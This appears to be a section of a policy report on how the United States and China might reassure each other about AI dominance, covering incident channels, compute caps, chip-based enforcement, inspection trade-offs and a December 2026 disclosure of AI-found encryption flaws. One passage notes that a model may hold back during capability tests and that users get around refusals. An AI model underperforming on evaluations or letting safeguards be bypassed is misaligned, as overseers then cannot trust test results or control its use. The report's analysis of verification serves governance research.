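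Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said on 10 November that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that when Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A week after Bessent's speech, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

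An incident channel could still make a strike on a runaway project less likely, because a government that had lost control of a model could use it to warn its rival and explain its response. The channel would not reassure a rival that fears a superintelligence firmly under American control.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions and that a human should always be involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), is vaguer. In it, Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control, but it contains no military pledge. Nine days after the meeting, *Trump and Xi agreed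 to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

Even a precise pledge to keep a human in charge would only make machines less likely to start a war by mistake. It would not stop a human from ordering a first strike, which is what a rival facing a DSA would fear. In the Pentagon dispute, the government had also refused to let a supplier rule out autonomous weapons, yet the president was willing to endorse a related principle in conversation with Xi. Both positions make sense for a government that wants to decide for itself what its limits mean, but such limits do little to reassure a rival.

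American policy that week also worked against reassurance. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models used in cyberattacks, and that the military agreement had nothing to do with this competition. Beijing has more trouble separating the agreement from the competition, because the longer and more secure the American lead looks, the more China has to rely on a promise about how the United States will use it.

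### The Paris Call

A group of governments and companies made a broader set of promises ten days before the Shenzhen meeting. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security commits them to a common framework for testing advanced models, and its rules for developers include mechanisms to shut models down, even during training and internal use. The signatories also promise to develop rapid warnings about serious incidents. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments and ten companies on 9 November, when others could still join. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, lists nine governments and nine companies. Only the Dutch text includes verification among the matters that urgently need results.

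Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call. Three leading American AI companies did (Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI), but no Chinese company appears on either list. The French group CeSIA complained that the agreement has no means of enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

The Paris Call contains no promise about what a state may do to other states with AI, so the absence of the two leading powers matters less here than it seems to. If both had signed, they would have accepted duties concerning misuse and loss of control but remained free to use an AI advantage as they liked. The call could reassure a rival only indirectly, through shared testing methods and published results that might give it a better idea of what American models can do. That might calm a government that had overestimated the models, but it would alarm one that had not.

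Their reasons for staying out may be a better guide to what is possible. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reported in September that China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI but is willing to continue the bilateral talks. For now, an agreement between the two governments seems more likely than one that includes everybody.

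### What China could copy

If China were about to take the lead, it would have to reassure the United States. Patell and Guest write only about American promises and leave open how other countries might adapt them.

China could easily match the declarations. It has said since its first nuclear test in 1964 that it will never be the first to use nuclear weapons, and it could make the same promise about AI-enabled first strikes. China's small arsenal made the nuclear promise somewhat more credible because it was of little use for disarming an opponent. An AI promise would have no such support, because the same systems could be used for a first strike or for other purposes.

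China could also write sovereignty into its models' specifications, perhaps faster than the United States, because Beijing already makes its AI companies keep their products within political limits. But Beijing could also order every company to remove the clause, and no Chinese company is likely to take the army to court over it. The Anthropic case casts doubt on American promises, but the dispute was public, and one federal court ruled against the government. A foreign observer can learn more about American limits from that dispute than about Chinese limits from a specification that nobody in China may challenge.

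Appointments would mean less in China, where one man holds most of the power. A leader who stays for decades makes sudden changes of aim less frequent, which eases the type shift problem while he rules. But his long rule also makes the succession more dangerous, and a rival state can't use an election date to predict when it will come.

War powers are the hardest measure for China to copy. The Chinese constitution gives the National People's Congress authority over war and peace, but the Communist Party controls the legislature, and the armed forces answer to the party. A law requiring the legislature's consent would neither stop a determined leader nor make him face consequences for acting. For the same reason, reporting secret weapons programmes to Chinese legislators would not reassure anyone in Washington.

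China therefore cannot use most of the measures that depend on independent institutions. To make a promise as believable as an American one, it would have to let foreigners check more for themselves, and it might have to open sites to them where the United States could at first offer a statute instead. Patell and Guest suggest that several countries acting together might have stronger options than one acting alone. A joint agreement would let each side make its promise conditional on the other's. The two promises would still not be equally believable, so American negotiators would probably ask for more inspection than they would accept in return.

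## Limiting or exposing AI capability itself

A promise not to use an AI advantage is hard to believe because the state that makes it keeps the means to break it. The state could instead limit what its AI and weapons can do, or let its rival examine them. Patell and Guest call the strongest measures of this kind foreclosure guarantees, steps that would make it very hard or impossible for a state to threaten a rival's survival. They would bind a later government with worse aims, much as the arms limits of 1954 would have bound a hostile West German chancellor. But limits on AI would be harder to verify than limits on bombers, which inspectors could recognise by sight, because the same AI system can help to design a medicine or a weapon, and its owner can copy it to another building overnight.

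### What a rival has to check

A rival has to be confident that the advanced AI systems it knows about either lack dangerous capabilities or would refuse to use them, whoever gave the order, and that there are no advanced systems it doesn't know about. Both are claims that something is absent. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) discusses how hard such claims are to verify for AI. Iraq's claim that it had no weapons of mass destruction was hard to verify for the same reason.

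A test can prove that a model has a capability, but failing the test is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it, since the testers may have prompted it badly or the model may have held back. Dangerous skills also tend to emerge as a by-product of general ability, so a developer would have to remove them deliberately and the rival would have to confirm that they were gone. Showing that a model will refuse dangerous requests is harder still, because users often find ways around refusals and the rival would also need to know that nobody had trained them away since the test.

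A model that always refused to design weapons might still discover a new material that engineers then used in a weapon. Banning all research with military uses would sacrifice much of what makes AI valuable. Models also help build their successors, so Patell and Guest suggest that each system might help build a new one only if the new one carried the same guarantee. They warn that nobody knows how to make behaviour persist reliably over many generations of models. A system built to resist changes to its principles would also be harder to correct if it went wrong, and a government could use the same technique to lock in bad principles.

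Hidden systems may be a bigger obstacle to reassurance than imperfect tests of known ones. Suppose a rival is 95 percent sure that the known American systems are safe but only 70 percent sure that there are no others. If the two judgments are independent, it is about 67 percent sure that both are true. Perfect tests of the known systems would raise that only to 70 percent. Once tests are fairly good, a government that wants to reassure its rival should work mainly on showing where its computing power is.

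### Counting chips and capping computation

Training the most capable models takes large numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can make, and data centres that use a lot of electricity. Two states could agree to cap the computation used to train any one model and to track every advanced chip from the factory onwards. The cap would change a rival's belief about how capable the next model could be, and tracking chips would change its belief about hidden projects.

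Yonadav Shavit proposed one way to check such a cap in 2023. Each chip would occasionally save a copy of the weights it was working on, and the developer would keep a record of every large training run. Inspectors would pick chips at random and test whether the saved copies matched the declared runs. Even if only 1 percent of a country's chips were doing forbidden training, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time.

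But inspectors can sample only the chips on their list. If a country has ten million chips and the count is accurate to within 1 percent, 100,000 could be missing, about as many as Colossus, Elon Musk's AI data centre in Tennessee, ran on when it opened in 2024.

A fixed cap on training computation also restrains AI less each year as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given level of performance fell by two-thirds every year, then after two years a model trained within the cap could match one that would originally have needed nine times as much. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Its developers spent far less than American companies spent on their leading models, and they credited better algorithms for part of the saving. The model surprised senior officials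 from the Biden and Trump administrations. Negotiators could lower the cap on a schedule, but they would have to agree on how fast algorithms were improving while each side hid its best ones.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to oversee AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips, with the aim that verification would still work even if some approaches failed. Some rely on security features inside the chips, some on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and some on people, for example through programmes that protect whistleblowers. If each of six independent checks had only a 30 percent chance of catching a violation, together they would have an 88 percent chance.

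That figure assumes that all six checks apply to the violation. A secret data centre would contain no approved chips or monitoring devices, so inspectors would depend on people who knew about it and were willing to talk. The same agreement would be easier to verify in the United States than in China, because an American engineer could go to a newspaper or Congress, while a Chinese engineer would have fewer places to report a violation and more to fear from doing so.

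Baker and colleagues concluded that developers had yet to build or stress-test many of these technologies. In February 2026 Patell and Guest still thought the field was at an early stage. Governments that wanted an agreement today would have to rely heavily on older methods, such as satellite images, electricity records, chip sales and visits to data centres. With those methods, they could locate a large data centre but learn little about what its chips are computing.

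### Rules built into the chips

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs) would build enforcement of an agreement into AI chips. A secure processor beside each chip would monitor its work and block anything that broke the agreed rules, and a tamper-resistant casing would protect both. Because this would prevent most violations, a rival would worry less about catching them afterwards.

The developers of FlexHEGs have estimated that the technology could still take "several years". Chips already in use would lack the device, so governments would have to find and retire them or wait until they became obsolete. The secure processor can measure how much computation a training run uses, but it would have difficulty detecting whether a chemistry model is being used to develop a drug or a nerve agent. FlexHEGs therefore look more promising for enforcing computing caps than for banning particular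 capabilities.

Their weakest point may be that American companies design most of the leading AI chips, so a Chinese inspector would have to establish that an American device had no hidden override. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia over possible "backdoors" in a chip it was selling to China. Nvidia denied installing any. A government that suspects American chips are being used to spy on Chinese users will not readily rely on them to restrain American users. Designing the chips jointly and dismantling finished ones at random might help, but both would expose commercial secrets.

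### Keeping rivals level

James Petrie and Onni Aarne, two of the main developers of FlexHEGs, discuss using them to preserve a balance of power even if one country would otherwise pull far ahead. Preserving that balance would remove the cause of the declining state's fear. In the first section's two-period example, the declining state could accept a drop in its chance of winning a war from 0.8 to 0.6, but not a larger drop. A leading state that kept the shift within that limit would not have to convince anyone of its good character or keep the two sides exactly equal.

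The leader could also share its AI models. It might let its rival use them over the internet, but it could end that access in a day, as Roosevelt ended Japan's access to American oil. But if it published a model's weights, no later government could take them back once others had downloaded them. Open weights therefore offer unusually good protection against Copeland's problem of the future.

Open model releases transfer only what the developer chooses to publish. A company or government may hold back a much stronger model, and a rival that downloads the public one can't tell how large the gap is. Sharing a model also doesn't equalize power, because a country with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many copies of it, or use the extra chips to train a better one.

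Open weights also reach everyone else, including people who want help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. AI Frontiers raises this danger about the open models of leading Chinese firms. A private transfer from Washington to Beijing would avoid it, but such a transfer is hard to imagine while the US government is tightening China's access to chips to stay ahead.

### Making an advantage hard to use

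Patell and Guest also consider ways for the United States to keep its powerful AI but make a first strike fail or not be worth launching. They call these mechanisms speculative and think the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits on its sovereignty today. They don't claim that it should. The mechanisms are meant for a situation in which preventive war looks like a serious danger and milder measures have failed.

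One proposal is for the United States to place valuable property in escrow and forfeit it if it breaks its promise. An ordinary deposit has to be returned at some point, and an aggressive government could wait until then to break its promise. Patell and Guest suggest using AI chips instead. The United States would house many of them in a country over which it had little control. It could leave them there indefinitely because it could still use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. Alternatively, the United States could get its deposit back a fixed number of years after its AI reached an agreed level of capability, which would give a rival that long to catch up or negotiate.

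In the previous section's example, dominance was worth 10 to an aggressive government, so the deposit had to be worth at least 10. If the host had a 50% chance of destroying the chips before American forces recovered them, the deposit would have to be worth 20. Because economic growth could make a fixed deposit trivial, Patell and Guest also consider deposits that grow over time or consist of things AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.

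Finding a host may be just as difficult. A country that depended on American protection might hesitate to destroy the chips, while one that did not could threaten to seize them whenever it wanted something from Washington. Other countries could also attack the chips, as Iran attacked Amazon's data centres in the Gulf. The arrangement does have one advantage for a worried rival, since an American government would have to strike both the rival and the host at once, which is harder than striking the rival alone.

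Another proposal is to build weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in 1987 that future technology might permit such "active shields". If enough of the American arsenal worked this way, a rival would have less reason to expect a first strike to succeed. The shields would not have to be perfect, because an attacker needs to be fairly sure of destroying its enemy's means of retaliation.

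A weapon of this kind has to judge whether an attack is under way, but its owner might fake an attack to unlock it, and an enemy might hide a real one to keep it locked. When negotiating the conditions for firing, each side would favour those it secretly knew how to fake. A rule about location would be simpler, because a machine can establish where it is more easily than who started a war. For example, a missile could disable itself on entering a rival's airspace. But it could not then retaliate against the rival's homeland either, so its owner would lose part of its deterrent.

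Nuclear powers already fit some weapons with locks that prevent anyone from firing them without authorisation. These locks restrain individual officers, but a lock on an active shield would have to restrain the government that owned the shield and could order its engineers to remove the lock. Even a missile defence that only ever shot down incoming missiles could make a first strike with other weapons safer for the attacker, because it would weaken the victim's retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 partly for this reason.

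Under automatic degradation, important American assets would lock or destroy themselves if sensors detected an American first strike. Military data centres might lose power, for instance. Because the penalty would be automatic, nobody would need the courage to punish a dominant state. The "snapback" of sanctions on Iran was a partly automatic penalty. Patell and Guest add that China may already have a crude version of automatic degradation, since Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that American agencies link to the Chinese state, has broken into American infrastructure.

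False alarms are the main drawback. Suppose the penalty is a loss of 10 and has a 2 percent chance each year of being triggered by mistake. Over ten years the chance of a mistake is about 18 percent, for an expected loss of 1.8. A state might accept that if it would otherwise be certain to face a preventive war with a loss of 3. If the annual chance is 5 percent, the expected loss rises to 4.0 and the state would do better to face the war. An enemy could also fake the evidence, and a heavier penalty would give it more reason to do so. An override would protect against such mistakes, but it would also let an aggressive government escape the penalty.

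Each of these restraints covers only the systems that contain it. A government could build new weapons or models without the lock, so its rival would still have to look for hidden programmes.

### Inspection can give too much away

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the need for inspection is the main obstacle to arms control in general. Inspectors have to see enough to confirm that a state is keeping its promise, but not so much that they threaten its security. Coe and Vaynman find that this tension undermined arms control in Iraq after 1991, between the great powers in the 1920s and 1930s, and during the Cold War.

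Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) why the problem is worse for some technologies. If a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors have to examine it closely. If it is also deeply integrated into the economy and the armed forces, close inspection exposes much else. Agreement is least likely when both conditions hold, as they increasingly do for AI. One data centre may serve a bank, a hospital and an army, and its chips look the same whichever customer is using them.

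Suppose a limit on AI is worth 1 to a state, but inspectors thorough enough to satisfy its rival would learn secrets worth 2. The state refuses, although it would prefer a verified limit to a race if it could keep its secrets. A monitoring device that revealed only a quarter as much would reduce the loss from exposed secrets to 0.5 and make the agreement worthwhile. Better verification technology could therefore do more to reassure the two states than a change in either government's intentions.

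Nuclear scientists have worked on a similar problem, designing instruments that measure a warhead and display only whether it passes an agreed test, so that the inspector does not learn how to build a warhead. The host worries that the instrument is leaking secrets, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged it. A device for checking AI would raise both worries, and it would have to check software that changes every few weeks.

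### What rivals can see without an agreement

States also watch each other without permission. AI Frontiers argues that such observation is too unreliable to support deterrence by threat of sabotage. Chips and data centres are visible but imperfect guides to progress, which may come from new algorithms or more efficient use of data. A breakthrough may happen faster than spies can report it, and the work is spread over many companies and sites. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud-computing service, the United States might mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence and attack. It might also miss a new kind of model.

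Chinese AI companies are harder to infiltrate than American ones. China's political system is closed, while at least a dozen American laboratories work on frontier models, often with lax security. But Chinese developers publish many of their models, which reveals some of what they can do. A government may trust what its spies find more than what a rival chooses to show it, though the rival can plant false information, probably to make its progress look slower than it is.

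Spying would be a poor substitute for inspection even if it worked perfectly, because a spy who learns enough to judge a rival's progress may also learn how to copy it. The leader therefore has reason to tighten its security, which makes it harder to observe.

These criticisms are weaker against agreed verification than against MAIM, because a state that wants to be believed can admit inspectors and explain what they are seeing. This cooperation makes known systems much easier to assess, but it helps less with an algorithm that exists only in a few engineers' heads, since inspectors have nothing to count.

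### When openness makes a rival more afraid

Even honest and successful inspection can backfire. Showing a rival what a system can do may convince it that the leader has limits, but also that the leader is far ahead. The rival in the previous section prefers war once it puts the chance of being trampled above 0.3. If it thinks there is a 0.5 chance that the United States will get a decisive advantage and a 0.5 chance that an American government would use it, it puts that chance at 0.25 and waits.

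American officials now show the rival their best models and safeguards. The safeguards lower the chance of misuse to 0.45, but the models raise the chance of a decisive advantage to 0.8. The rival now puts the danger at 0.36 (0.8 × 0.45) and has a reason to attack. The visit would have helped keep the peace only if the safeguards had brought the chance of misuse below about 0.38.

Openness therefore works best for a state whose rival overestimates it. If the rival had first put the state's chance of a decisive advantage at 0.8 and the visit had lowered that estimate to 0.5, even unimpressive safeguards would have been enough. A leader that is actually far ahead would do better to set a credible limit before revealing its capabilities, or to reveal both together.

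### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

Two American companies recently had to decide how much to reveal about a dangerous capability. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that tests of their unreleased models had led each of them, independently, to mathematical flaws in some of the encryption that keeps internet traffic secure. The flaws do not affect the American post-quantum standards, newer encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public.

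The two companies had told the American government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not disclose the affected algorithms, their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. Both are hurrying to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027.

The government had known for months. According to *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026), which summarises an Axios report, private talks between the companies and the National Security Agency (NSA) began in the summer. Google took part to a lesser extent. The companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared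 that China could steal it. It is unclear whether all of them paused.

The public learned of the discoveries in stages. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other agencies denied that there was an "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA had nevertheless called the discoveries a "significant threat" to encryption, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Herald, *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026). Eight large technology companies backed the call to move faster, according to Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. Two days before these warnings, Anthropic had published an unrelated theoretical attack on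 the newer standards, which added to the confusion. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the joint statement as an attempt to calm fears after a week of mixed messages.

### How other governments reacted

Britain had more information about the discovery than the public did. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, said the centre had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. He confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use, but would not name them (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Britain kept its 2030 deadline for moving its most important systems. The prime minister's office endorsed the American assessment, according to *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (The News International,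 2026).

*Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie* (Claessens, 2026) reports that the European Commission shared the American concern and that Germany's cybersecurity authorities did not rule out shortening their own deadlines. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN relayed the warning in *NSA and Big Tech sound alarm over AI threat to encryption* (2026), but a news report is poor evidence of how the Chinese government judged it.

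### What a rival could infer

A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that at least two American companies had models able to find new weaknesses in widely used encryption. Because the companies made their discoveries separately, luck is a less likely explanation, and other laboratories with similarly capable models might find the same weaknesses. The official could also look for clues in the NSA's guidance, which told operators to remove several encryption methods, including some common on websites. But the agency may have had other reasons for listing some of them, so the guidance would not reveal for certain which methods had the new weaknesses.

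The official could not tell how far ahead the Americans were, because the companies had withheld the dates. He also did not know how much computing power a working attack would take, or whether American intelligence had already tried one. The NSA defends American networks, but it also spies on foreign communications. Keeping the method secret protects everyone from criminals and hostile states but would also preserve an American advantage in espionage, so a government would have withheld it whether its intentions were good or bad.

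The warning is somewhat better evidence of American intentions. A government that cared only about reading other countries' messages might have kept quiet, because a public warning encourages its targets to change their encryption. But the United States also relies on the same weak encryption, and it could not secretly move all its banks and companies to new methods. An aggressive government that valued continued spying at 4 and protecting its own economy at 5 would also issue the warning. The warning would distinguish aggressive governments from benign ones only if American exposure were small, and Washington's haste suggests it was not.

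The warning could still reduce the danger to China without proving anything about American aims. If Chinese ministries and banks move to sound new encryption, the weaknesses will be of little use against their future messages, whoever governs in Washington, though the change will not protect messages that another country has already recorded. China must also decide which new methods to trust. It has been running its own competition for stronger standards and published 119 proposals in September 2026, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026). Researchers in Finland and China credited Chinese AI models with helping to find 63 weaknesses in those proposals, 25 of them critical. These were experimental designs, which are easier to fault than encryption that has survived years of scrutiny, but the work suggests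 that China has some ability in this field.

The reported pause is the closest thing in the case to a limit on capability. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, reported that the agency was considering tighter restrictions. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, compared its role to a secret regulatory regime. According to Constantin's summary of VandeHei's report, the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. An American government that can quietly stop its companies has some of the control it would need to keep an agreement with China. But a rival that learns of a pause from a news report cannot check it, and has no reason to assume that the NSA also stopped its own research. The companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries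 from making similar discoveries.

Washington could have given Beijing much stronger evidence of restraint by privately naming the affected algorithms, because it would have given up an intelligence advantage that an aggressive government would want to keep. But it would also have told Chinese codebreakers where to look before American networks had finished moving off those algorithms.
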